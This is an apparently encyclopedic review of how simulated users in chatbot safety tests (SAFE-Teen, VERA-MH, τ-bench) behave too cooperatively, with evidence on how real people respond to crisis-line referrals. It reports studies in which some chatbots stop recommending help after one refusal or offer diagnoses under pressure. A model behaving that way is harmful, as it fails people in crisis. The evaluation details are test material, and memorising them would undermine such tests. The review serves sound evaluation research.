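# Over-Cooperative Simulated Users in AI Safety Conversations

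## What is a simulated user, and when is it too cooperative?

A simulated user stands in for a person in a test of a chatbot. Usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes the user's messages from instructions, but sometimes the evaluators use a fixed script. After the conversation, a person or another model grades what the chatbot did. AI companies and academic groups use this method to check how chatbots treat people who mention suicide, press for dangerous advice or lose touch with reality. A common complaint is that the simulated user gives way too easily, by taking the chatbot's advice, dropping its own request and thanking the chatbot for the crisis-line number.

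### Why evaluators simulate users

The simplest safety tests send a chatbot one message and grade its reply. But harm can build up over many messages, and testing a long conversation requires someone to talk to the chatbot. Real patients are the obvious candidates, but they are also the hardest to justify, because the test could expose people in crisis to a chatbot not yet known to be safe. *TherapyGym* (2026), a framework for evaluating therapy chatbots, lists risk management, consent and repeated exposure to poor models among the obstacles. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026), a system for auditing AI mental-health support, adds a shortage of real patient conversations with AI that would suit a controlled experiment.

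Paying healthy people to act the part removes some of the danger, but evaluators have to hire them again for every new model. By comparison, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) estimate that evaluating one provider with *VERA-MH*, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, costs about $220. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) gives privacy as another reason to simulate users, since simulation reduces the need for real users' data. An evaluator can also copy a simulated conversation at its fifth message and continue the copies in two different ways, whereas a person can't have the same conversation twice without remembering the first.

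Real transcripts partly solve this problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has taken conversations that users shared through a feedback button and had newer models continue them from the middle. The user's words are real, but the person who wrote them cannot react to the new reply. To get reactions, Anthropic also has one model play out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges while another grades the transcript. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also mentions new evaluations that simulate extended mental-health conversations.

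### One test, step by step

Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, tested 18 chatbots on conversations with simulated teenagers. Their set-up has all the usual parts.

1. Someone writes a persona, meaning the history, mood, goal and manner of the character. For SAFE-Teen, clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each with an opening message and facts that the teenager could reveal later.
2. A simulator model receives the persona and the conversation so far and writes the next user message. Mock and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra after clinicians compared its texting with a smaller model's. Some models break off to refuse when the role is a distressed person, and *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) settled on Gemini 2.5 Flash partly because it stayed in role.
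3. The assistant under test receives the message, without the persona, and replies. Steps 2 and 3 then alternate.
4. A stopping rule ends the conversation. SAFE-Teen allows up to 20 exchanges. Other tests let the simulated user decide. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customer sends a stop signal only once its goal is satisfied, as Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, observes.
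5. A judge scores the transcript against a rubric, a written list of criteria. SAFE-Teen has 22, and for each one a model decides whether it applies and whether the assistant passed, partly passed or failed. Where at least two of three clinicians agreed on a rating, the judge matched them 91% of the time, though most of those ratings only concerned whether a criterion applied at all.
6. The evaluators combine the ratings into an aggregate score.

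The last step is one place where the simulated user's temperament affects the result. In an invented example, evaluators score 100 conversations on whether the assistant "holds its limit when the user presses". The user presses in 40 of them, and the assistant fails in 10 of those. The failure rate is 25% if the evaluators count only the 40 conversations with pressing, and 10% if they count the other 60 as passes. Suppose a more compliant simulated user presses in only 8 of 100 conversations, and the assistant still fails in a quarter of those. The first rate stays at 25%, but it now rests on 8 conversations, which is too few to trust. The second rate falls to 2%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

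The choice of simulator model matters too, because of how developers build these models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how documents such as news articles, code and forum conversations continue. Predicting a forum quarrel well requires imitating people who are rude or stubborn, so the model learns to imitate many kinds of characters. In assistant-style post-training, developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to make the assistant's replies more helpful and accurate and less harmful. When an evaluator tells such a model to play the user instead, it tends to keep cooperating and pursuing the task. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency "assistant bias".

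### Too cooperative compared with whom?

A simulated user is over-cooperative when it gives way more often, sooner or more warmly than comparable real users do in the same situation. Agreeing with the assistant is not an error, since some real people take its advice or thank it for a phone number. Suppose 70 of 100 simulated users agree to a suggestion. If 70 of 100 real users would also agree, the acceptance rate is realistic, however docile the transcripts look. If only 40 would, the simulator's rate is 30 percentage points too high.

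So nobody can diagnose over-cooperativeness from one transcript. Most of these projects ask experts, in some form, whether the simulated conversations seem realistic, but experts can still miss the problem. A clinician could find each of 100 polite simulated teenagers believable and not notice that none of them quit in anger.

The definition calls for a comparison with real people in a matched situation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the simulated customer's place on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, dealing with the same automated agent. Chen objects that even this comparison is too favorable to simulators, because the participants were instructed to pursue an assigned goal, and a person told to book a flight never really decides not to. Chen therefore compared simulated customers with real ones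 in sales chats for a Chinese matchmaking service, where people were deciding whether to spend their own money. The objection seems right for any test where the user's willingness is in doubt, which surely includes crisis conversations. A comparison group is harder to find for those conversations. Belli and colleagues concede that it is unclear what the standard of realism should be, since therapy transcripts don't show how people talk to chatbots.

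Over-cooperativeness also covers at least five behaviours, and a simulator can get one right and another wrong. Two of these are accepting redirection, which means agreeing when the assistant tries to steer the user towards something safer, and dropping the goal, which means no longer asking for the original thing. People can easily do one without the other. For example, a user might agree that it would be wise to sleep on it, then ask again two messages later in different words. SAFE-Teen has separate versions for a teenager who goes along with a refusal, one who rephrases the request and one who applies emotional pressure.

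Referrals, meaning suggestions of help outside the chat, are also worth counting separately when a simulated user welcomes them, because someone may happily try a breathing exercise and still refuse to phone anybody. Warmth matters as well as agreement. For example, early simulated users in VERA-MH thanked the chatbot profusely.

A simulated user that discloses everything at once makes the assistant's job easier, even without agreeing to anything. A conversation can't test whether a chatbot notices hints of danger if the first message states the danger outright. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, found an earlier version of their simulated user "too direct and forthcoming" to be realistic. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that simulators in customer service supplied complete information up front. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*,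 report that real users tend to put partial effort into each message and refine the request as they go.

The fifth behaviour is never leaving the conversation. Jeong and colleagues note that real users often quit a task midway because they are confused or no longer trust the system, while simulators carry on until they reach the goal. In Chen's sales chats, a real customer wrote "Busy" at a point where the simulated one asked "How much?" This behaviour inflates success rates on task benchmarks. Its effect on safety tests is less clear, because a user who stays gives the assistant more chances both to repair a bad reply and to make one.

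All of this concerns what users do inside the chat, not what they do afterwards, since a simulated user does nothing once the chat ends. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that only a minority of people who see crisis-line information while searching online about suicide call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 real users tell a chatbot they will call and 15 actually do, while 90 of 100 simulated users say they will. The simulated users are too cooperative by 30 percentage points, the difference between 90 and 60. Comparing the 90 with the 15 who called would give 75 points, but 45 of those come from the ordinary gap between what people say they will do and what they do. Refusals don't reliably predict later action either, since someone who snaps at the chatbot may still call the crisis line the next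 morning.

### Level and sensitivity

A simulator can get the level of resistance right (how often users resist overall) and still be a poor test instrument if it gets the sensitivity wrong (how much their resistance changes with what the assistant does). For example, one assistant might respond to a distressed user with only a phone number, while another first asks what has happened. Half of the users talk to each assistant. The numbers are again invented.

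| | Resist after the bare number | Resist after the question | Level | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |
| Simulator A | 20% | 10% | 15% | 10 points |
| Simulator B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Simulator C | 45% | 5% | 25% | 40 points |

Simulator B would pass any check of its average, but it is useless for choosing between the two assistants. Simulator C is much too cooperative, but it reproduces the difference between them exactly. Which fault is worse depends on the evaluator's purpose. Picking the better assistant requires a simulator that is sensitive to differences between assistants. Estimating how often real users will refuse an assistant also requires the simulator's average level of cooperation to be right.

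*ConvApparel* (2026), a study of simulated shoppers, tests how sensitive they are to the assistant's quality. When the researchers replace a good shopping assistant with a bad one, a valid simulator should become more frustrated and more critical, as human shoppers did.

Chen's sales study shows that a simulated user can get one of the two properties, level and sensitivity, right and the other wrong. After a neutral question from the sales agent, 10.6% of real customers resisted, compared with 2.4% of simulated ones. After a push to close the sale, the figures were 18.9% and 10.7%. The simulated customers' resistance was about 8 points too low both times, but it rose by 8.3 points, the same as in real customers. Their level was therefore wrong and their sensitivity right, at least on this comparison, which rests on 85 and 169 messages. For deliberation, the sensitivity was wrong. After a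 neutral question, few customers in either group were weighing up a purchase (3.5% of real and 4.7% of simulated), but after a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers and 75.2% of simulated ones were. The simulated customers reacted far too strongly to the pitch, so sensitivity can be too high as well as too low.

Chen also told the simulated customers that they could be uninterested or impatient. Their average closeness to a purchase then nearly matched that of the real customers. But the instruction made them more reluctant in general, including in conversations where the real customer went on to pay.

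### One opening, two tests

An invented case shows what a single user reply can change. A man writes that his ex-girlfriend is lying to him and that he wants to get into her email to prove it. The assistant declines, says that not knowing must be painful, and suggests that he call someone he trusts tonight, perhaps his brother.

In the compliant version, he answers, "You're right, that was a stupid idea. Thank you, I'll call him now." The assistant wishes him well and the conversation ends. The judge finds a clear refusal, a kind tone and a sensible referral.

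In the reluctant version, he answers, "My brother's sick of hearing about her. And I'm not asking you to break in, I just want to know how password resets work."

The assistant's opening was identical in both conversations, but with the reluctant man it has to recognise that the milder question is the old one reworded, and find something else to offer once the brother is no longer an option. It might also need to consider the woman's safety. An assistant that explains password resets fails this test, even though it got full marks with the compliant man. Which man is more realistic depends on how many real users would answer each way.

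Mock and colleagues ran this kind of comparison at scale. They copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot set a limit, then continued it with a teenager who either accepted the limit or pushed back. With no added instructions about teenage users, chatbots wrongly offered a mental-health diagnosis 11.8 percentage points more often when the teenager pushed back.

Nepal and colleagues scripted a simulated user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every referral, up to ten times. All 17 chatbots they tested recommended outside help, nearly always in the first reply, so a test with a user who gratefully accepted that advice would have shown little difference between them. After a single "no", however, eight of the 17 stopped recommending outside help in at least half of their conversations, while the most persistent continued through nearly all ten refusals. The researchers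 acknowledge that how long a chatbot should persist is an open question.

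## How do real people respond to refusals, redirection and crisis-line referrals?

Many people don't follow up a referral. Published follow-up rates range from under 1% to over 90%, depending on who the people are, who makes the referral and what counts as following it up. Nearly all of these figures measure uptake (whether people go on to use the help) rather than whether they accept the referral during the conversation, so they are only indirectly relevant to simulated users.

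### How many people use the help?

The lowest figures come from search advertising. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes an ad for the national suicide hotline that ran on Google searches for suicide-related terms in the United States for 16 days in 2019. Google showed the ad 16,505 times, and people clicked it 664 times. After those clicks, 101 calls to the hotline followed, which is 15% of clicks and 0.6% of views.

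The 99.4% figure can't be read as the share of suicidal people who refused help, because Google counts views rather than people, some searchers were probably worried about someone else, and people could have called from a hotline banner that may have appeared above the ad. Scrolling past an ad is also a much weaker act than turning down a suggestion in conversation. Although the paper's title mentions a randomized trial, the researchers never compared people who saw the ad with people who didn't. They randomized only a later Australian campaign, to test whether a web page tailored to the visitor's age engaged people better than a general one.

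Koko, a peer-support app, is closer to a chatbot. Its users describe their troubles to other users through a messaging bot. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied 1,580 users whose posts Koko's software or moderators had flagged as a possible crisis. The bot asked them what was wrong and showed them a list of crisis services. In the control group, which received only the list, 39.8% of those who answered a follow-up question said they had tried one of the services. Most of those who answered did so within about half a day. Koko's users were also young, averaging 18 in a separate survey.

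Screen layout may matter as much as wording. About 3,800 people a month take a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. Some 70% of them score as severe, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle et al., 2024) reports a trial with visitors who had severe thoughts and little inclination to call. At the end, the screen offered two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and 35.7% of the people who had read only the standard advice chose the helpline. These were volunteers who had stayed to the end of a study, so they may have been more willing than the average visitor. But the researchers had excluded everyone who said at the start that they were very likely to call.

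People don't reliably follow up referrals from humans either. Gould and colleagues (2007), cited in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014), found that 35% of suicidal crisis-hotline callers who had received a new referral to mental-health care had kept or made an appointment two to four weeks later.

*Treatment Engagement* (Lizardi and Stanley, 2010) reviews earlier research on people who have attempted suicide. Between 11% and 50% refuse outpatient treatment or drop out very quickly, and up to 60% attend no more than a week of treatment after leaving the emergency department. The 11% to 50% range combines people who refused treatment with people who agreed to it and then stopped going, which would look like opposite responses in a transcript.

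Uptake can also be high. *An emergency department intervention for linking pediatric suicidal patients* describes a trial with 181 suicidal patients aged 10 to 18. Of those who received usual care from staff with some extra training, 76% attended outpatient treatment afterwards. Of those who also received a family therapy session and follow-up phone calls, 92% did. Parents presumably explain some of this, since a ten-year-old doesn't usually decide alone whether to see a therapist.

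### What a "no" in the chat predicts

The Koko trial also provides something close to an acceptance rate. The bot asked people in the treatment group how likely they were to try the services it had just listed, and 21.8% chose "very likely". The rest chose "not likely", and the bot then showed them short messages about their reasons. The table shows what the two groups later said they had done. Its head counts are calculated from the percentages that Jaroszewski and colleagues report, and cover only people who answered the follow-up.

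| Answer to the bot | People | Later said they had used a crisis service |
|---|---|---|
| "Very likely" | 71 | 49 (69%) |
| "Not likely" | 254 | 110 (43%) |

Of the 159 people who said they had used a crisis service, 110 had first told the bot that they probably wouldn't. The messages may have changed some of their minds, and all of these figures are self-reported. Still, this is the opposite of the overpromising one might expect. Among users who told the bot that it had misjudged them and they weren't in crisis, 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service anyway.

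An evaluator who set a simulated user's acceptance rate from uptake data would therefore have set it far too high for Koko's users. Nearly half of the treatment group used a service, but only about a fifth said yes at the time. The 21.8% doesn't apply to every setting either, because Koko's users pressed one of two buttons. In a text box, some of the "not likely" group might have typed "thanks, maybe later", which a judge could easily score as agreement.

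### Why people decline

The Koko users who said "not likely" could choose reasons from a list. The most common was "I just want to chat" (53.1%), followed by not wanting the police called (42.5%), thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%), distrust of professionals (19.7%) and not having a phone (13.7%). The Dutch visitors chose from a different list, and most often said their problems weren't serious enough. MDedge, a medical news site, reported on a survey of 118 young adults in Oregon with suicidal thoughts and money worries, in which those who had never texted a crisis line doubted that it would work or felt embarrassed. Another survey, *Predictors of not wanting to seek help or information for suicide thoughts*, found that people who agreed they would tell no one if they were depressed were less inclined to seek help.

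These rankings depend heavily on which reasons the researchers offered as options. Koko deliberately left out one common reason, that users weren't really in danger and could handle things themselves, which 13% of users had given in an earlier sample of 245 written answers. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was true and didn't want to contradict people who might be right.

People's reasons for declining a referral matter for simulation because different reasons call for different replies. Someone who fears a police visit might be reassured to learn how rarely crisis lines send one, while someone without a phone needs a service that works by text. In their audit of 17 chatbots, Nepal and colleagues used a script in which the user declines because they would "rather keep talking to you". That resembles the most common answer from Koko users, though they wanted to chat with other people,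 on an app built for that. The script doesn't mention police, phones or cost. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that real people also soften, explain or reverse their refusals.

### Can a better referral change the answer?

The messages in Koko's treatment group addressed the reason each user had picked for not using a crisis service. A user who feared the police, for example, read that fewer than 1% of calls lead to an emergency visit. Among people who answered the follow-up, 48.9% of the treatment group had used a crisis service, against 39.8% of the control group. It isn't clear that the messages caused the difference, because the bot asked only the treatment group how likely they were to use the services, and the question alone may have prompted some people to reconsider. One of the three researchers was a co-founder of Koko.

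The Dutch trial, which was based on an idea from Koko's, did not increase use of the helpline link. Of the visitors who saw messages tailored to their reason for not calling, 33.1% chose the helpline button, compared with 35.7% of those who saw the standard advice. The tailored messages raised people's stated likelihood of calling later by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. According to Nepal and colleagues, interventions that encourage help-seeking often improve attitudes but, on average, don't change behaviour.

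The two trials don't directly contradict each other. Van der Burgt and colleagues measured immediate clicks among people who were all reluctant, while the Koko figure is based on people's own reports hours later and includes those who were willing from the start. Both trials suggest that a few well-chosen sentences have a modest effect at best.

Practical help seems to do more, though not always. In the studies Lizardi and Stanley reviewed, patients who had stopped attending treatment were more likely to return after a nurse visited them at home. Phone calls four and eight months after discharge made no difference. A fixed appointment improved attendance only at hospitals that mostly referred patients to their own services, where the next step was presumably easy.

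These trials give a rough idea of how easily a realistic simulated user should be persuaded. The groups differed by zero to about 16 percentage points, and the largest difference took a family session and several phone calls. A simulated user that refuses a bare phone number but regularly accepts it after one warm sentence is probably too easy to persuade. The comparison is loose because people might agree in a chat more readily than they follow through. Chatbots also rarely use Koko's approach. In Nepal and colleagues' audit, only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user.

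### Do people in more danger refuse more?

Psychologists use the term "help negation" for the tendency to refuse or avoid help as distress grows. Wilson and Deane (2010), in *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation*, surveyed 302 Australian university students aged 18 to 25. Students with stronger suicidal thoughts were less inclined to seek help from friends, family or professionals, and more inclined to seek no help at all. Depressive symptoms strengthened this pattern for seeking help from friends, from family and from no one. If the pattern holds generally, simulated users who readily accept help are least realistic in conversations where the risk is highest.

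But the students were reporting intentions, and studies of behaviour often find the opposite. *Suicide Risk Help-Seeking Among Middle- to Old-Age Adults*, a review of earlier research, found that people with current or past suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts were more likely to seek help. *Intentions and barriers to help-seeking in adolescents and young adults* found that young people with clinical levels of depressive symptoms had sought more help in the past than their peers, but intended to seek less in future. Perhaps people who are very unwell have more reason to look for help, and some of them come away disappointed.

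In Onie and colleagues' Australian search campaign, people whose searches stated suicidal thoughts outright clicked on the ad 3.5% of the time, compared with 5.1% for vaguer searches about loneliness or debt. This looks like help negation. But once on the website, the first group was more likely to engage with it (31.4% against 21.9%), which could mean looking for support services, following a link to call one, or staying for two minutes. Overall, about 1.1% of ad views led to engagement in each group. The first group's results are based on only 118 clicks.

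Neither of the two online trials found that people at higher risk were more reluctant to use crisis services. In the Koko trial, how likely people said they were to use the services was unrelated to their suicidal thoughts or level of risk. In the Dutch trial, the severity of people's thoughts didn't predict whether they chose the helpline, but all of them scored as severe, so severity varied less and any relationship would have been harder to detect.

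Help negation is a good reason to include reluctant personas in a test set, but it isn't strong enough to justify making every high-risk persona refuse.

### How people describe a chatbot's refusal

Most of the evidence so far concerns ads, menus and clinics. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people about chatbots directly. They surveyed 32 Americans who use chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They count it as a refusal when a chatbot either says outright that it can't help or steers the user to another topic.

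Several users had been hurt or angry. One felt "kind of betrayed" when the chatbot wouldn't take his or her side in an online argument. Another mentioned that alcohol tires him more now that he is older, and found it infantilizing when the chatbot told him to speak to a doctor. A disabled woman resented being told to take a walk outside. She also distrusted 988, the US crisis line, because it had once checked her location and because a call can lead to a police visit.

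The man who mentioned alcohol hadn't asked for medical advice, so his irritation shows how people react when a chatbot misreads them, but it is little evidence of how someone in danger responds to a well-judged referral. The woman's objections to the crisis line are relevant to that question, and repeating the number would hardly address them.

One man became angry and sad when the chatbot stopped talking about a subject with him, and felt he was losing a friend. He later said that "ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance", and wished he had listened sooner. He also pointed out that he lives ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. A transcript of the conversation would have recorded his anger but not this later view.

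Wording affects these reactions, though not always as a developer might expect. The woman who distrusted 988 liked a companion app that cited its own limits and said it was still learning to talk about the topic. But she preferred a blunt refusal to a gentle change of subject. She thought gentle redirection may be easier on newcomers, but that regular users learn to recognise the stock phrases and start to distrust everything around them. A simulated user normally has no prior experience with chatbots unless its persona includes it.

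*Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, a survey by Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), found that people's intentions to turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts were largely unrelated to their intentions to turn to other people, according to Nepal and colleagues' summary. A persona who confides in a chatbot therefore needn't be hostile to human help or especially open to it.

### Do users often resent referrals?

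The interviews by Tang and colleagues are good evidence that resentment happens and explain where it comes from, but they can't show how common it is. Only 13 of the 32 users surveyed had been refused themselves, and the researchers chose the six interviewees for variety.

The survey ratings were milder than the interview responses. Participants rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64, slightly below the midpoint, and professionals gave 4.07. Individual ratings varied widely. The researchers took the examples from news stories and Reddit, and acknowledge that most described bad experiences, so a fairer selection might well have scored higher. Users and professionals together rated the long-term effects (4.07) better than the short-term ones (3.49), which fits the account of the man who was angry at first and grateful later.

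In a larger test, Koko's follow-up asked users whether the bot had done a good job of helping them, and nearly 75% said "good" rather than "bad". Even among people who hadn't used any of the crisis services, 70.2% said "good". They were rating the bot as a whole, and annoyed users may have ignored the question. Still, that much approval from people who didn't use the services suggests that most people didn't resent being shown a list of them.

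There is good evidence that people often decline or ignore referrals, but not that they often resent them. For a simulated user, a friendly "no thanks, not tonight" is at least as defensible as an angry reply, and probably harder for a chatbot to recognize as a refusal.

### What chat logs can and can't settle

Logs of real conversations record users' reactions as they happen. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta et al., 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Only 69 messages from users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help in 56.4% of these cases, which leaves perhaps 40 occasions when a user could have reacted to a referral. The paper's summary of results describes how the chatbots responded to these messages, but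 not how users reacted to the referrals.

Moore and colleagues observe that many participants went through repeated crises while chatting, and suggest that giving people crisis-line numbers may not be effective. This is weak evidence about referrals, because a person can call a crisis line, get through the night and be in crisis again a month later, and because in more than 40% of cases the chatbot had neither discouraged self-harm nor mentioned outside help.

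How the researchers got the logs matters even more. Some came through a support group for people harmed by AI, and others from volunteers who answered an appeal about chatbots that might unintentionally cause harm. Moore and colleagues then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, which makes sense for a study of how delusional conversations develop. But someone who took a chatbot's advice in the first week, saw a doctor and got better would have had little reason to join the support group. The sample is therefore likely to miss people for whom a referral worked.

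A broader source is MHUsage, a privacy-preserving dataset on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, which the independent AI research group Transluce released in August 2026. Transluce used anonymized information about real use from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users more realistic. The main findings Transluce announced concern how 77 versions of AI models treat simulated users, so they don't supply the missing acceptance rate for real users.

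Even a perfect sample of logs would contain many conversations in which the user stops replying. A user who goes quiet after receiving a crisis number may be calling it, asleep, or too angry to reply. If an evaluator drops these conversations, the acceptance rate covers only the users who kept replying. Assuming that all the silent users rejected the referral, or that all of them accepted it, would be a guess.

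Koko's control group shows how much an estimate of uptake can depend on assumptions about people who don't answer. Of its 805 members, 130 said they had used a crisis service, 197 said they hadn't, and 478 never answered. Uptake was 16% if none of those who didn't answer used a service, 40% if they used one at the same rate as those who answered, and 76% if they all did. The two extremes are unlikely, but the data don't rule out a figure well above or below 40%. Ordinary chat logs provide even less information, because they don't include a follow-up message like the one Koko sent to ask about use.

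## How far do simulated users differ from real ones when both are measured?

Most direct comparisons of simulated and real users involve ordinary tasks, such as changing a flight, returning a purchase or asking a chatbot to write a CV. None of the studies below compares simulated people in crisis with real ones. On most of the ordinary tasks, simulated users are politer, more forthcoming and easier to satisfy than people. But the difference varies a lot between simulator models, and in one recent comparison four of the five models pushed back more than people did.

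### Customer service

Each of the 165 tasks in τ-bench gives the customer an identity and a goal, such as returning an air purifier. Zhou and colleagues collected three conversations per task from 451 American adults. They then had 31 simulator models play the same customers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the assistant every time. They compared the messages on four dimensions of behaviour using word lists and pattern matching.

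| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Polite words, very short messages, dashes, repetition | GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of messages, people in 15.3% |
| Information pattern | How early and how densely the user gives names, order numbers and so on | UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gave 4.8 such details per message, people 2.6 |
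| Clarification | Hedging, certainty, questions, and pushback such as "are you sure?" | GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of messages, people in 7.3% |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, people in 8.4% |

To turn these figures into a score, Zhou and colleagues compare the simulator's figure M with the human figure H on each measure:

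score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A measure scores 100 when the simulated and real figures are identical. GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The score for each dimension is the average of its measures' scores. The User-Sim Index is the plain average of the four dimension scores and two other components. One is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between the assistant's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The other measures how closely the simulator's answers to a satisfaction survey match people's answers.

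DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average, 76.0, across six scores: 45.1 for style, 86.6 for information, 74.5 for clarification, 87.6 for error reaction, 87.8 for success rates and 74.3 for the survey. Comparing groups of human participants with each other gives 92.9. The lowest average, 46.5, went to a model that its developers had trained specially to imitate people. The paper prints the scores twice, and a few differ by more than four points, so small differences in rank mean little.

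The index doesn't measure cooperativeness as such, because it counts the size of a difference from real users but not its direction. A simulated customer who is far too rude loses as many points as one who is far too polite, and some of the points depend on things like dashes. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a separate team (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) planted ten faults in simulated users to see which scoring methods would detect them. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten, which included an instruction to approve broken work, although the test used software and design projects rather than customer service.

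The individual measures and the transcripts give better evidence of over-cooperativeness. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago, but the assistant finds the wrong booking. The human customer repeated "Wrong reservation", while the GPT-4o customer apologised and then told the assistant to add three bags to a trip from Seattle to Dallas.

The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with all four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models failing to follow complicated instructions rather than to realistic stubbornness. When GPT-5.1 rated the assistant after the chat, it gave much higher ratings than people did for how human the assistant seemed, but slightly lower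 ones for whether the assistant had completed the task.

The evidence on frustration is mixed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators don't express it realistically, but on the 50 tasks for which they give detailed figures, words of frustration appeared in 1.3% of people's messages and 1.3% of GPT-5-mini's. These counts cover every message, whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake. On error reaction as a whole, people scored 93.5, GPT-5.1 scored 88.1, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.3.

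Asking GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person helped in some ways and hurt in others. The new prompt instructed it to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% measured for people on the same tasks. But words of frustration became rarer, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human baseline may itself be too cooperative. The participants had assigned goals, as Chen objects, and Zhou and colleagues also discarded conversations in which, according to an AI judge, someone hadn't followed the instructions with reasonable effort. That check is sensible, but it could easily have excluded participants who got fed up and quit. Real customers probably differ from simulators by more than these participants did.

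### Which simulator, and which people?

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the assistant the same (GPT-4o) and changed only the simulator model. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise an assistant's score by nearly nine percentage points by switching simulators.

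Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the tasks. They chose the 18 so that the assistant's success rates with GPT-4o customers were evenly spread from 0% to 100%, which made the simulated average 50% by design. With the American participants, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time, 4.8 percentage points below that average. The 67% to 76% reported above is not comparable with the 45.2%, because it comes from a different mix of tasks.

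The errors were larger at particular levels of difficulty, averaging 15.1 points, and they went in both directions. The assistant succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of this is probably chance, because tasks that give extreme results in five runs tend to give less extreme ones when repeated.

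The gap between simulated and real customers also depends on who the real customers are. The assistant's success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly its average with simulated customers. It was 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and 33.4% with those speakers aged 55 or over.

A lower success rate with people can come from confusion as well as resistance. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and found that the user had caused the failure in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones, which they attribute to human misunderstandings, ambiguity and partial compliance. Politeness is the clearer sign of over-cooperativeness. Polite expressions appeared in 39.2% of simulated customers' messages and 19.9% of people's.

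### Customers who don't want to buy

The matchmaking customers in Chen's study had no assigned goal. The data cover 2,790 real sales chats, 793 of which ended in a payment. For the main test, Chen stopped 374 chats at about three points each and had a simulator write the customer's next message, given the real conversation so far. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-point scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

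The simulated messages were 0.40 steps too close to a purchase for customers who never paid, but only 0.09 steps too close for those who eventually paid. Among the non-buyers, the customer resisted in 25.1% of real messages and 13.5% of simulated ones, and weighed up a purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. The simulator often replaced a refusal with mild interest, but the share of messages in which the customer decided to buy was 4.3% in both cases. A simulator built on DeepSeek's model gave nearly the same results.

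Chen puts most weight on the difference between buyers and non-buyers, and argues that simulators cannot lose interest in the right conversations. This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because the simulator is given only the conversation so far, whereas a real customer's next message reflects intentions that may not have shown yet. Even a simulator that replied with exactly the mix of messages real customers write at that point would seem too keen compared with customers who later refused, and too reluctant compared with those who later paid.

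This is roughly what happened with Chen's instruction that customers could be uninterested. With it, simulated non-buyers were 0.10 steps too keen and simulated buyers were 0.19 steps too reluctant. Chen concludes that the instruction merely moved the error from one group to the other, but even a perfect simulator would show some of this pattern. The average across all customers is sounder evidence of over-cooperativeness, because a perfect simulator would not be too keen on average. Without the instruction, the simulated customers were too keen by an average of 0.24 steps.

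The method also does not fully support the paper's title, *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*. Chen compared messages only at points where the real customer had written one, so the comparison left out the point at which a customer stopped replying.

### Everyday chatbot use

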